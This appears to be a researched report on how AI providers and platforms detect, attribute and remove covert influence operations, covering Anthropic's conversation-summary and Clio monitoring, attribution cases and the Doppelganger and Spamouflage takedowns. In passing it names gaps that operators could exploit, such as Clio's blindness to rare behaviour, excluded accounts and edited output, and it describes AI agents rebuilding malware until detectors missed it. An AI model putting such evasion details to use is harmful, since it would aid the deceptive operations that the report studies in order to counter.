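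Anthropic summarizes conversations in two stages. A model first condenses each exchange into a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), including what the user seems to want and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit in one prompt, so a model can then describe the account's overall behavior and rate how harmful it appears. This second summary cites particular exchanges so that a human reviewer can check them. In an early test, staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. They assessed the second-stage summaries less formally, because broad conclusions about a user are harder to mark as right or wrong. Anthropic built the system to monitor Claude's use of computers, and says it can also help spot automated influence operations.

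But if an operator spreads the work over many accounts, each account's summary may look innocent. Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", searches across accounts instead (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic and language. The system then converts the topic descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones. A model names and describes each group, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, it assigned 94% to the correct broad topic.

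Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. The company investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and banned them. Because Clio compares meaning, it found some abuse that a search for identical text would have missed. But it needs many similar conversations to form a group, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare behavior. A lone operator who writes a few posts a day is more likely to show up in a summary of the account or to be missed entirely.

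Investigators can also look for an operation's habits, which Anthropic calls behavioral signatures. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program named "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detection around the operation's signatures. It does not say which ones it uses, but the same unusual batch of requests would be easy to recognize on a new account.

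Once investigators suspect an account, they can search the internet for text the model wrote. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's output exactly. Such a match confirms that the text was meant for publication and shows where it was published. OpenAI, for example, traced six of seven tweets from one prompt. Editing makes matches harder to find. For the former Sputnik Moldova editor, Anthropic found just one exact match, a Telegram post, along with RIA Novosti headlines that differed slightly from Claude's versions.

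Investigations often begin without an automated alert. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists leads from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources alongside those from the company's own detection tools. Those tools found the Malaysian election platform and the four accounts writing for Russian state media, while investigators found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research group.

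### Why a 99% detector is usually wrong

Operators are rare, which is a problem for every automated method of finding them. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to an influence operation. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the operators (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 operators and about 10,000 innocent users. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to operators, is 99 / 10,099, or about 1%.

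Requiring a second signal can greatly improve precision. Suppose the second signal catches 90% of operators with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the company acts only on accounts that both signals flag. The second signal would flag 89 of the 99 operators and, if its errors are independent of the first signal's, only about 10 of the 10,000 innocent users. Precision would rise to about 90%, but 11 of the original 100 operators would escape.

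| | Operators flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Both signals, independent mistakes | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| Both signals, second repeats 10% of the first's mistakes | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |

The last row shows how much depends on the signals being independent, which they rarely are in practice. A newsroom that publishes in several languages may ask a model for articles in a fixed format, run many accounts from one office and post at the same minute each day. Signals based on these habits are all likely to wrongly flag the newsroom. Conversely, an operator who takes the trouble to buy clean devices will probably use proxies too, and so may evade two signals at once.

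Signals based on the same conversation are especially likely to be wrong about the same cases. When Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to score groups of conversations for how concerning they were, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with how often Anthropic's existing classifiers flagged them. Some correlation is desirable, since both ought to rise with real harm. But if both models mistake a security lesson for an attack, the second score increases confidence in the error without providing new evidence. For the same reason, Silva and colleagues use their multiplied p-values only to rank accounts and warn that the results are not calibrated probabilities.

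### Evidence from outside the conversation

A second signal is more informative if it comes from a different kind of evidence. For LKM Company, the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, that evidence was public. The agency had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and run all the sites from a single installation of the web software. Each site had its own X account. More than 250 other accounts, most of them created in June and July, posted comments to promote the articles.

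The sites published the near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025. The tone varied by region, but the timing fits the pattern that step 1 of the coordination method is meant to detect, applied to websites instead of accounts. Pacheco and colleagues had experimented with using the method to find websites that only pretended to be independent.

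The timing alone would not have been enough. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish the same story within minutes, but they do not usually invent their reporters or hide that they share an owner. Anthropic says, however, that it found the Claude account through its existing investigations into influence operations in the region. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic describes the disruption as early because hardly anyone seemed to be reading the articles. But its report covers accounts it acted against from December 2025 onward, so the sites ran for nearly three months after the Congo articles, if not longer, before it acted.

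Only a small part of an operation may pass through a model, as the case of the International Burke Institute shows. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts. The users wrote their instructions in Russian, asked ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their origin, and posted the results on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Most of the posts promoted articles on the institute's website, some under the institute's name and others from accounts that resembled ordinary users. One user also had ChatGPT write German posts for a Telegram channel, while another made logos for a dozen channels and asked for summaries of what those channels had published.

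The website itself was mostly made without OpenAI's models, and none of its articles came from them. It claimed to have experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and it ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One paper on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. An article about Germany referred to the country's "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests that someone had machine-translated the article.

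If OpenAI had looked only at its own logs, it would have seen a few people promoting a think tank. Links in the posts led to the rest of the operation. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta identified 24 accounts and pages on Facebook and Instagram, and about $6,400 in ads, which the operators had paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta also found Instagram personas with AI-generated faces that appeared in AI-generated videos, which were not among the uses OpenAI described.

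### Detection when every operation uses AI

Meta reported in August 2026 that every influence network it described had used generative AI. Some used it only for profile photos, while others automated the production of text, images and video. AI can improve an operator's comments, but the operator still needs accounts to post them. Meta said it had identified the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and analysis of the connections between accounts.

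The Israeli network, for example, used AI to write a different, relevant comment each time, so a search for repeated text would have found little. But the pattern of who promoted whom stayed the same. Clusters of its fake accounts kept commenting on the network's own pages to make them look popular, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child".

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) independently supports Meta's view. The study compared 99 Reddit accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency with about 12,000 ordinary users. The best of several classifiers based only on users' actions, such as starting a discussion, replying or waiting, scored 94.9% on a version of F1 that gives operators and ordinary users equal weight. A classifier based on the users' text scored 91.2%. The gap was much wider after just three actions, when a simpler behavioral classifier, based on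 how often users took each action, scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. This was partly because the Russian accounts tended to open several discussions in quick succession, while most newcomers started by replying. But these accounts date from 2015 to 2018, and their operators had no AI to help them imitate ordinary users.

*TeleTwin* (2026) argues that language models have made it easy to avoid surface signals such as many accounts pushing identical content into a trending topic. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, when they suggested that an operator could use GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to paraphrase messages. They therefore compared sequences of hashtags, which they expected paraphrased posts to share. An operator can now tell a model to vary the hashtags too, and can let it choose when each persona posts.

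Meta's detection method also limits its finding. Meta relies on behavior, so it will mostly find networks that behave suspiciously and miss those that don't. One exception on its list is the Burke Institute's accounts, which Meta found after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta's evidence shows that using AI does not by itself hide an operation, but not how many operations AI has helped to hide. Meta expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary.

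### The privacy cost

Much of the evidence a social platform needs is public or consists of technical records such as logins. A model provider has to examine private conversations, in which people discuss their health, their employers and their politics. In the base-rate example, if a company sends every flagged account to a human reviewer, staff will read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people to find 99 operators.

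The mistakes affect some people more than others. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. The classifiers also flagged programmers asking about network security and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat abilities. For influence operations, the people most at risk of a mistaken review are probably campaign staff, activists and journalists, because they write a lot about politics and sometimes have good reasons to hide their location.

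Clio reduces the need to read conversations, but its strongest privacy protections do not apply to enforcement. When Anthropic uses it to study how people use Claude, the system discards groups with too few accounts, and a model removes descriptions that reveal private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. Anthropic switches off both protections in safety investigations because the purpose is to find particular accounts. A small number of authorized staff can then trace the results to individual users and read the flagged conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

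Two-stage summaries limit human reading in a different way. In Anthropic's early use of the system, a reviewer read the summary of an account first, then read the cited conversations and a random sample only if the summary suggested a violation. This reduced the number of conversations people had to read and the number of people reading them, although a model still processed every conversation. Sumers and colleagues say the summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text. This makes sense because a summary of someone's intentions over several months may reveal more than any single conversation.

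Anthropic excludes some accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organizations whose contracts bar the company from retaining their data. An operator working inside such an organization, or through a service it provides, would be much harder to find.

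## Working out who is behind an operation

A company whose rule concerns behavior can remove a network without knowing who runs it. It may still want to find out, because investigators who know an operator can connect separate campaigns, and because the public will ask who was trying to influence it. The resulting judgment, called attribution, involves four questions:

1. Which accounts belong together?
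2. Which country do the operators work from?
3. Which organization runs the accounts?
4. Who pays for the work or directs it?

A company may be able to answer only some of these questions. In the LKM case, Anthropic connected the fake news sites, traced them to France and named the agency that ran them, but it could not identify the agency's customers. The sites carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically took the Congolese government's side. Anthropic saw signs that the work might serve customers with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but found no evidence that any government directed it.

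### Facebook's first attempts

In Facebook's April 2017 white paper, *Information Operations and Facebook*, Weedon, Nuland and Stamos wrote that the company was "not in a position to make definitive attribution" to the sponsors of the activity it had seen around the 2016 US election. They added that its data did not contradict the US intelligence finding against Russia. That is a weak claim, since data that revealed nothing about the operators would not contradict the finding either.

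Accounts differ on how much Facebook knew. François and douek read the sentence as a hint that the company could already attribute part of the activity to Russians. *Facebook Reportedly Cut Russia References From April Election Report* (Huddleston, 2017) relays a Wall Street Journal story based on anonymous sources. According to the story, Facebook cut all mention of Russia on the advice of its lawyers and policy staff, because it was still mostly speculating about Russia's role.

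On July 31, 2018, Facebook published a method for working out who is behind an operation, in a post by Alex Stamos, its chief security officer and one of the white paper's three authors (Facebook, 2018). Stamos distinguished the group with "primary operational responsibility" from its real-world sponsor, which might be a government, a political organization or someone else. He sorted evidence into four kinds and applied them to 32 pages and accounts that Facebook removed that day.

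| Kind of evidence | How Facebook would use it | What it had on the 32 pages and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Political motive | Not at all in public statements | No assessment |
| Coordination with a known group | With caution; a shared secret counts for more than open contact | A known Internet Research Agency account had been an administrator of one page |
| Tools and techniques | To compare cases, but never as the only basis for naming someone | Some resembled the agency's methods in 2016 and 2017 |
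| Technical forensics | To name someone publicly if confidence is high | Too little for high confidence |

The shared administrator is weaker evidence than it looks, because Facebook had also seen genuine political groups interact with the agency's content. The similar techniques were hard to interpret because Facebook and others had described them in public, so anyone could have copied them. Stamos concluded that the operators might be the agency with better security or a separate group. Facebook removed the network without naming who was behind it and passed its technical findings to US law enforcement.

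Stamos excluded political motive because a company lacks the human sources and intercepted communications an intelligence agency has. In a later interview, First Draft's *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, he said much media attribution seemed to rest on a guess about which government stood to gain. Such guesses are unreliable because many people share the same motives. A post that helps the Russian government could come from an intelligence officer, a paid contractor or a sincere admirer.

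### The accounts that moved from Russia to Venezuela

Twitter's best-documented mistake shows how a wrong attribution can spread. Its public database attributed more than 3,000 accounts to the Internet Research Agency. On February 8, 2019, Twitter removed 228 of them because it now believed a different network, in Venezuela, had operated them.

These 228 accounts were fewer than one in ten of those listed, but they had posted a great deal. Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that most of them became active in mid-2017 and posted many links to ReportSecret, a website whose articles mostly came from a hyper-partisan site called Truthfeed. They made it look as if the Russian agency had tweeted far more after the 2016 election than before it, a surge that disappeared once Twitter moved the accounts. The Senate Intelligence Committee had displayed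 a chart of the surge at a hearing in August 2018. Bloomberg itself had reported that month that copied Truthfeed stories made up as much as 95% of the agency's English-language tweets in October 2017.

Twitter said little about the cause, but company officials mentioned several similarities between the two networks, including their use of the same relatively obscure phone provider to create accounts. A shared provider can help investigators distinguish a troll farm's accounts from ordinary ones, but it may barely help them distinguish one troll farm from another. Suppose the Russian agency used the provider for 60% of its accounts, compared with 1% of ordinary users. The provider would then be 60 times as common among the agency's accounts, and anyone using it would deserve a closer look. But if a Venezuelan troll farm used it for 50% of its accounts, the provider would be only 1.2 times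 as common among the agency's accounts as among the troll farm's. Providers that sell numbers cheaply and ask few questions may well attract several troll farms.

Other Venezuelan accounts caused similar confusion. In January 2019, Twitter published data on 764 accounts that behaved like suspected Russian ones, but said it could not definitively tie them to any foreign government's operation. In June, Twitter added 33 connected accounts. It said it had seen early signs of a link to the Internet Research Agency, but that further analysis pointed to a commercial entity from Venezuela. It did not name the company or its clients.

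Researchers at Clemson University had studied the public data for months and noticed the copied articles. They could not have discovered from the tweets alone that the attribution was wrong, because the phone records and other evidence behind it were private. Patrick Warren, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg that coordinated activity was relatively easy to identify but hard to attribute to a particular actor, even with all of Twitter's internal data.

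### From a location to a sponsor

Technical records are most useful for working out where operators are, but they can mislead even about that, because operators can hide behind proxy servers or work through hacked computers. Stamos described new analysts who find a Chinese internet address and suspect the Ministry of State Security, when it is more likely that someone has taken over a Chinese computer with outdated software.

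A correct location may also suggest the wrong organization. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China* describes a network linked to earlier activity by the Russian agency. Twitter judged that the network operated from North Africa, so its location alone would have pointed away from Russia. Conversely, in January 2019 Twitter published 418 accounts that mostly appeared to come from Russia and often behaved like the agency's, but it would not attribute them to the agency.

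These limits exist because the logins, devices and phone numbers a platform records belong to whoever operates the accounts. A ministry that hires an agency by contract and pays by bank transfer may never use the platform itself. Drawing on experience at the Stanford Internet Observatory, DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that technical signals might make Twitter confident that a network was operating from China, but they did not always show who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

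State direction is also a matter of degree. Stamos borrowed a ten-step scale from Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict. It runs from "state-prohibited" attacks, which a government tries to stop, to "state-integrated" ones, which its own forces help carry out. Facebook put the hackers who stole emails before the 2016 election at the "state-integrated" end because it had linked them to Russian military intelligence. The US government helped it reach that conclusion and also indicted officers of the agency. Stamos reported only that most observers seemed to place the Internet Research Agency between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered". Facebook was highly confident about which organization had run the accounts, but the public was still debating how far the Russian state controlled that organization.

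### Operators who name their employers

A model provider may find the name of the organization behind an operation in the operators' conversations with its model. Operators ask models to polish their work reports, which may include a letterhead, a job title or the client's name.

Three accounts that Anthropic banned in 2026 contained evidence of this kind. Anthropic linked each to an Iranian state propaganda institution:

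- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry;
- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad;
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users disguised their locations with VPNs and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Some of the documents they produced also had institutional branding in the footers. The culture ministry's organization, for instance, had its branding on a nine-part plan for influence work abroad and on arrangements for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, documents that few outsiders would have reason to write.

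Anthropic checked these details against other evidence. Public sources confirmed the roles of the two people who led the Mashhad command room. For the Bina account, public sources and technical data from the account both pointed to a director-level official. This evidence let the investigators name organizations, and in the Bina case come close to identifying an individual, without relying only on what the users typed.

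Conversations can also connect accounts that share no technical traces. Anthropic found no common account infrastructure among the people behind a network linked to the Mojahedin, the exiled Iranian opposition group. But they shared an AI agent, whose memory files contained the same operating instructions, approved sources and banned words. At least four of them worked for the group's official media outlets. They often used the phrase "per our contract", and a committee approved their work. Anthropic thought these details made central direction likely but could not verify how much control there was.

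### The operation linked to the UAE

In another case, the documents named the intended readers. One user set up an AI persona called "Deadshot" and gave Claude the same doctrine file in hundreds of sessions. The file called for an operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt. The user also managed around 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss organization.

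Much of the work concerned Sudan. UN experts and others have accused the United Arab Emirates of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) notes that the UAE denies this. The user compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions for the testimony specified that neither speech should mention the UAE.

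Anthropic linked the operation "with high confidence" to UAE government officials. It reported that the doctrine file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, and that the user had funded the accounts that amplified it. This is weaker evidence than the Iranian users' statements about their own jobs. A consultant hoping for a contract might prepare briefings for a minister who had never asked for them. The funding makes it less likely that the user was an unpaid enthusiast, but Anthropic did not say where the money came from. It may have better unpublished evidence, which outsiders cannot assess.

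### Boasts, forgeries and role-play

Operators have reasons to lie about themselves. Anthropic traced an election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's documentation described it as "military-grade", and its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures. A company that exaggerates its results to win customers may also exaggerate its political connections.

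Official branding is poor evidence by itself, particularly when the suspects routinely forge documents. The Russian operator Anthropic found in the Central African Republic used original design files to produce fake messages from the country's gendarmerie and defense ministry. The Bina account wrote in the voice of a spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and an investigator who took that at face value would have attributed the account to the wrong institution.

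Role-play also causes confusion because users routinely tell models to adopt a character. In a Chinese surveillance case, the user told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. A novelist or a researcher testing the model might write the same instruction. Anthropic also had evidence of how the user worked, including a detailed operating manual and a daily routine of processing at least 15 to 30 foreign news articles. It judged, with medium confidence, that the user was a contractor with government clients.

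An operator could plant a rival's name in the hope that the company would publish it. Stamos treated a shared Google Analytics tag, a piece of code that website owners use to measure traffic, as weak evidence that sites were connected, partly because it is easy to fake. Typing a false employer into a chatbot is easier still. Keeping up the pretense over months of routine work would be harder, especially if the invented job had to match public records about a real person. That is why the corroboration in the Iranian cases matters so much. In the Central African Republic case, Anthropic had help from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that independently confirmed the identities of those involved.

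### Clients behind contractors

An operation's sponsors are hardest to identify when they hire someone else to run it. This is common, according to Stamos, who said most political disinformation came from semi-professionals with some connection to the politicians they helped.

In the Malaysian case, a user requested one million artificial views for an account belonging to the prime minister. The operators also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got it. None of this shows that the prime minister or the regulator bought anything. Contractors can promote a politician to impress a potential client, or because someone else is paying.

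Anthropic went a little further in the Kenyan case, describing the tweets as "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition", partly because of their pro-government tone, though it did not know the operator's identity. This is close to inferring who is responsible from political motive, which Facebook had ruled out in 2018. Since the operator also worked for shops, the political tweets may have been another commercial job. Anthropic was more cautious about the Bangladeshi network that favored the Awami League, saying it had no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

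OpenAI also did not attribute one of the two Chinese networks in its June 2026 report to a specific organization, even though the users' vocabulary was typical of China's public security system. Vocabulary can narrow the possibilities, but a police officer, a contractor and a former officer might all use the same terms.

### What "high confidence" means

The companies express uncertainty differently. Twitter required "clear, verifiable associations" with a state-affiliated actor for its archive. OpenAI relies mainly on words such as "likely" and "consistent with", as when it describes who employed the operators behind the data center comments.

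Anthropic often grades its confidence as high, medium or low, and at its best it grades different questions separately. In the surveillance case with the role-playing analyst, it had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same user, but only medium confidence that the user was a contractor. In a case involving surveillance of Uyghurs in Syria, it had low confidence that a contractor, rather than a state security body, had done the work. These grades show readers which part of the attribution is most likely to change.

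But Anthropic's account of its influence cases does not define its confidence grades, and OpenAI's June report does not define "likely". US intelligence agencies have published definitions of both kinds of term. In their January 2017 report on Russian interference, "high confidence" generally meant that a judgment rested on high-quality information from multiple sources, though it could still be wrong. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that report's judgment that Putin had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. A separate intelligence directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%. It distinguishes probability from confidence because analysts can think something is likely while knowing that their sources are poor.

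The companies know these conventions. Stamos said many people on their intelligence teams came from agencies such as the CIA, the NSA and Britain's GCHQ. Facebook had internal standards for its confidence in an attribution and, in effect, separate standards for what it would say in public. A company's public claim of "high confidence" may therefore reflect its tolerance for embarrassment or legal risk as well as the strength of its evidence.

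Academic research offers more precise measures, but mainly for deciding which accounts belong together. Silva and colleagues could calculate how often two unrelated accounts would look equally similar by chance, but nobody can make the same calculation for a claim that a ministry paid for a campaign. A company could record how many of its "high confidence" attributions later proved right, although the truth seldom becomes public. Twitter's corrected attribution of 228 accounts shows that mistakes happen, but not how often.

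Defining words such as "linked" and "directed" would also help. Anthropic calls the Deadshot operation "UAE-directed" in its heading but links it to UAE officials in the text. Direction by a state would belong fairly high on Healey's scale, but a link to officials could fit several steps. For the Iranian attributions, Anthropic describes the footers, technical data and public sources behind them but does not give a confidence level. Readers can judge that evidence for themselves, while in the UAE case they mostly have to trust the confidence level Anthropic gives.

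A company's interests can also affect whom it names. Stamos said that the major technology companies could attribute operations to Russia relatively easily because they had no offices there and little business to lose, which was not true of China or India. Stamos advised journalists to ask whether a company had held back to protect its finances or its staff. Anthropic had a financial reason to hold back on the UAE. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) calls Abu Dhabi a part-owner of the company. Anthropic still published the case three months later, which suggests that the investment did not fully protect the UAE.

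## Removal and how operators adapt

Platforms usually remove all of a network's accounts at once. Removing them one at a time could let the operators work out what had given them away and protect the rest. Research on extremist websites supports this use of surprise. *Bad Gateway*, a 2025 report listed by the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, found that sites could become less popular when hosting companies and other suppliers cut them off, especially without warning.

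Closing accounts does not stop operators from opening new ones. Meta therefore uses software and investigators to watch for recidivism, the return of an operator it has already removed. It also blocks links to the operation's websites, sometimes bans the company behind it, and publishes findings that governments can use when they consider sanctions.

Operators still try to return. In 2023, Meta removed a network in Turkey and Iran that it connected to one it had taken down five years earlier. Accounts linked to an old operation also tried to establish themselves on Meta's Threads app within 24 hours of its launch that summer, according to Rosen's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*.

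### Doppelganger after the first takedown

Meta considers Doppelganger the most persistent covert influence operation from Russia. It began soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and tried to weaken support for Ukraine through copies of real news websites. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) described more than 60 such sites, aimed mainly at Germany, France, Italy, Ukraine and Britain. Meta first took down the network in September 2022. In December it named two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and the Social Design Agency, as the operators and banned both. The EU sanctioned them in July 2023.

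The operators kept going and changed their methods several times:

| Period | What Doppelganger did |
|---|---|
| June to mid-September 2022 | Posted direct links to the copied news sites |
| After the first takedown | Registered backup domains, often with misspelled names |
| From late October 2022 | Sent readers through subdomains of another website |
| From the end of 2022 | Sent readers through unrelated domains, probably hacked ones |
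| By late 2024 | Ran large numbers of ads with a short text over an image and no link |
| Late January to March 2026 | Stopped on Meta's services for more than a month |
| March 2026 | Resumed the same kind of ads, now aimed at Hungary |
| Late May 2026 | Returned to France and Germany but dropped Israel |

The backup domains protected the copied sites, which had taken a lot of work to build. A reader who clicked a link passed through one or more of these throwaway domains before reaching the fake article. By August 2023, Meta had blocked over 2,000 of the operation's domains and tens of thousands of attempts to run fake accounts and pages. But it could block links only on its own services, and many of the websites stayed online.

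The operators put far less effort into their accounts. Many of their pages had names made of two adjectives, such as "Frizzy Impeccable". Even their more elaborate work could fail completely. Nobody on Meta's services engaged with a fake Washington Post article that used the name of the paper's Berlin bureau chief and a forged video in which Volodymyr Zelensky supposedly admitted to being a CIA puppet.

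The later ads, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere", did no better, since automated systems typically block them before anyone sees them. Meta did not explain the operation's pause in early 2026. Meta's defenses, a lapsed contract or new instructions from a client may have caused it. The operation returned with the same tactics but a new target, a country about to hold an election, which suggests its instructions had changed.

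Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger were running smaller campaigns. Two involved ANO Dialog, a state-linked organization founded by Moscow's city government.

| Organization | Main targets | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency | EU and Ukraine | 21 | About 1,300 on Facebook |
| ANO Dialog | Armenia's June 2026 election and Armenians abroad | 51 | About 9,600 on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram |
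| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries | 144 | About 8,000 on Facebook and 900 on Instagram |

These campaigns took more care to look genuine. The Armenian one used personas whose AI-generated videos matched their profile photos, and it promoted real news articles that suited its purpose. The campaign run with the PR firm asked leading questions in opinion polls, ran some of the polls under the name of a fictitious research institute, and then advertised the answers as statistics. In the US, it placed favorable coverage of the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev on websites that publish articles for money, while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively.

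Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality and reach of such campaigns. The ads without links fit that description, but the smaller campaigns fit it less well. They had gathered some followers, though Meta did not say how many were real, and their personas were more convincing than "Frizzy Impeccable". Blocking the crude campaign may have encouraged the operators to try better methods.

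### Spamouflage spreads out

Graphika named the Chinese operation Spamouflage in a September 2019 report. At the time, the operation concentrated on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. As these platforms began to detect its accounts, it turned to smaller services, including local forums in Asia and Africa, and used its remaining accounts on the large platforms to link to what it had published elsewhere.

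In August 2023, Meta announced that it had removed an influence operation with 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts. Meta began investigating after public reports about the harassment of a human rights organization, and eventually found the operation on more than 50 platforms and forums. It also connected the operation to many clusters it had been removing separately since 2019, and linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

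The operators worked in groups across China, some hundreds of miles apart. Each group kept office hours, with breaks for lunch and supper. The groups shared proxy servers and posted identical "personal" comments, occasionally with a serial number still attached. An account typically posted the same article five to ten times over a few days. Because accounts on many services did this, one article could appear hundreds of times, and no single platform could remove it entirely. Meta was not sure the operators had planned this, and they may simply have been trying to meet a quota.

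All this posting attracted very few real readers. About 560,000 accounts followed the removed pages, but Meta judged that the operators had probably bought the pages from spammers, along with fake followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. Nimmo, then at Meta, told NPR that nothing suggested the operation had been "systematically landing any kind of audience" anywhere on the internet (WQCS, 2023). The few exceptions came when real influencers on Twitter and YouTube shared its posts.

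Similar activity continued after the takedown. The ChatGPT user who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi in October 2025 described operations on more than 300 foreign platforms, involving thousands of accounts. The user called a website that published dissidents' personal information a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI linked this unusual phrase to Spamouflage because it also appeared in the logo of a site OpenAI had tied to the operation in 2024. One X account insulted a Chinese dissident in January 2025, posted nothing for ten months, and then joined the attacks on Takaichi.

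The same user described how the teams tried to use the platforms' enforcement against their critics. The user said the teams had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI found Hui's account restricted in November 2025 but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. Automated removal can therefore help operators if they learn to trigger it against someone else.

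### Reach, cost and displacement

Researchers know little about how well takedowns work. Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Key Takeaways*, which accompanied a 2024 policy guide, rates ten responses to disinformation. It rates the removal of inauthentic networks as modestly effective but notes that evidence is limited. It gives a lower rating, limited effectiveness, to "statecraft, deterrence, and disruption", a category that covers government action. The Doppelganger case is consistent with that lower rating, since the Social Design Agency was still running campaigns nearly three years after the EU sanctioned it.

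Doppelganger and Spamouflage drew little engagement, but it is unclear how much of that was due to removal, since both operations posted careless, repetitive material that might have failed anyway. The case for removal is clearer when a network already has a large following. In 2023, Meta removed a network run by four Turkish social media agencies. The network had about 1.3 million Facebook followers and had spent about $667,000 on ads. The agencies could open new accounts quickly, but they would have to win back the followers.

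Removal can also raise an operator's costs, as Doppelganger's constant need for new domains shows. If an operator pays $500 for 1,000 accounts and each gets 200 real views before the platform removes it, the operator pays $2.50 per thousand views. If faster detection cuts the average to four views per account, the price rises to $125 per thousand.

That increase would matter to a client who wanted an audience, but it might not matter to a contractor paid by the post. Meta similarly said that the companies behind Doppelganger had an incentive to exaggerate their results and keep going as long as somebody paid them.

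AI may also make it easier to recover from detection. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until the products no longer detected it. Influence operators could similarly automate replacing blocked accounts and websites. Meta said in August 2026 that it had not yet seen threat actors use such agents extensively, but it expected the speed of adaptation to matter more.

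Displacement, the movement of an operation to another service, is the easiest effect to observe. Most research on it concerns real extremist communities. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) examines people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a less moderated alternative. Those Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr as a comparable group who had kept their Twitter accounts.

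Other studies found that removal shrinks an audience even when some people move elsewhere. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examined a campaign to force an extremist forum offline. The forum came back after several weeks of interruptions, but its activity and traffic fell by about half. According to HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities*, roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that removing prominent individuals also reduced the online attention they received.

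*Disrupting hate*, by researchers at Meta, is the study closest to a platform takedown. It examined six cases in which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organizations, using differences-in-differences, a method that compares how one group changed after an event with how a similar, unaffected group changed over the same period. After the removals, people on the edges of the organizations' audiences saw and posted less hateful content. Those closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first, but Rosen reports that they too became less engaged over time.

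These findings apply only loosely to covert operations. A banned extremist may have loyal fans who will follow them to Gettr. Spamouflage had hardly any real followers to take along, so it probably neither lost nor gained much by moving to a Nigerian forum. Its staff also had a different reason to continue, because posting was their job.

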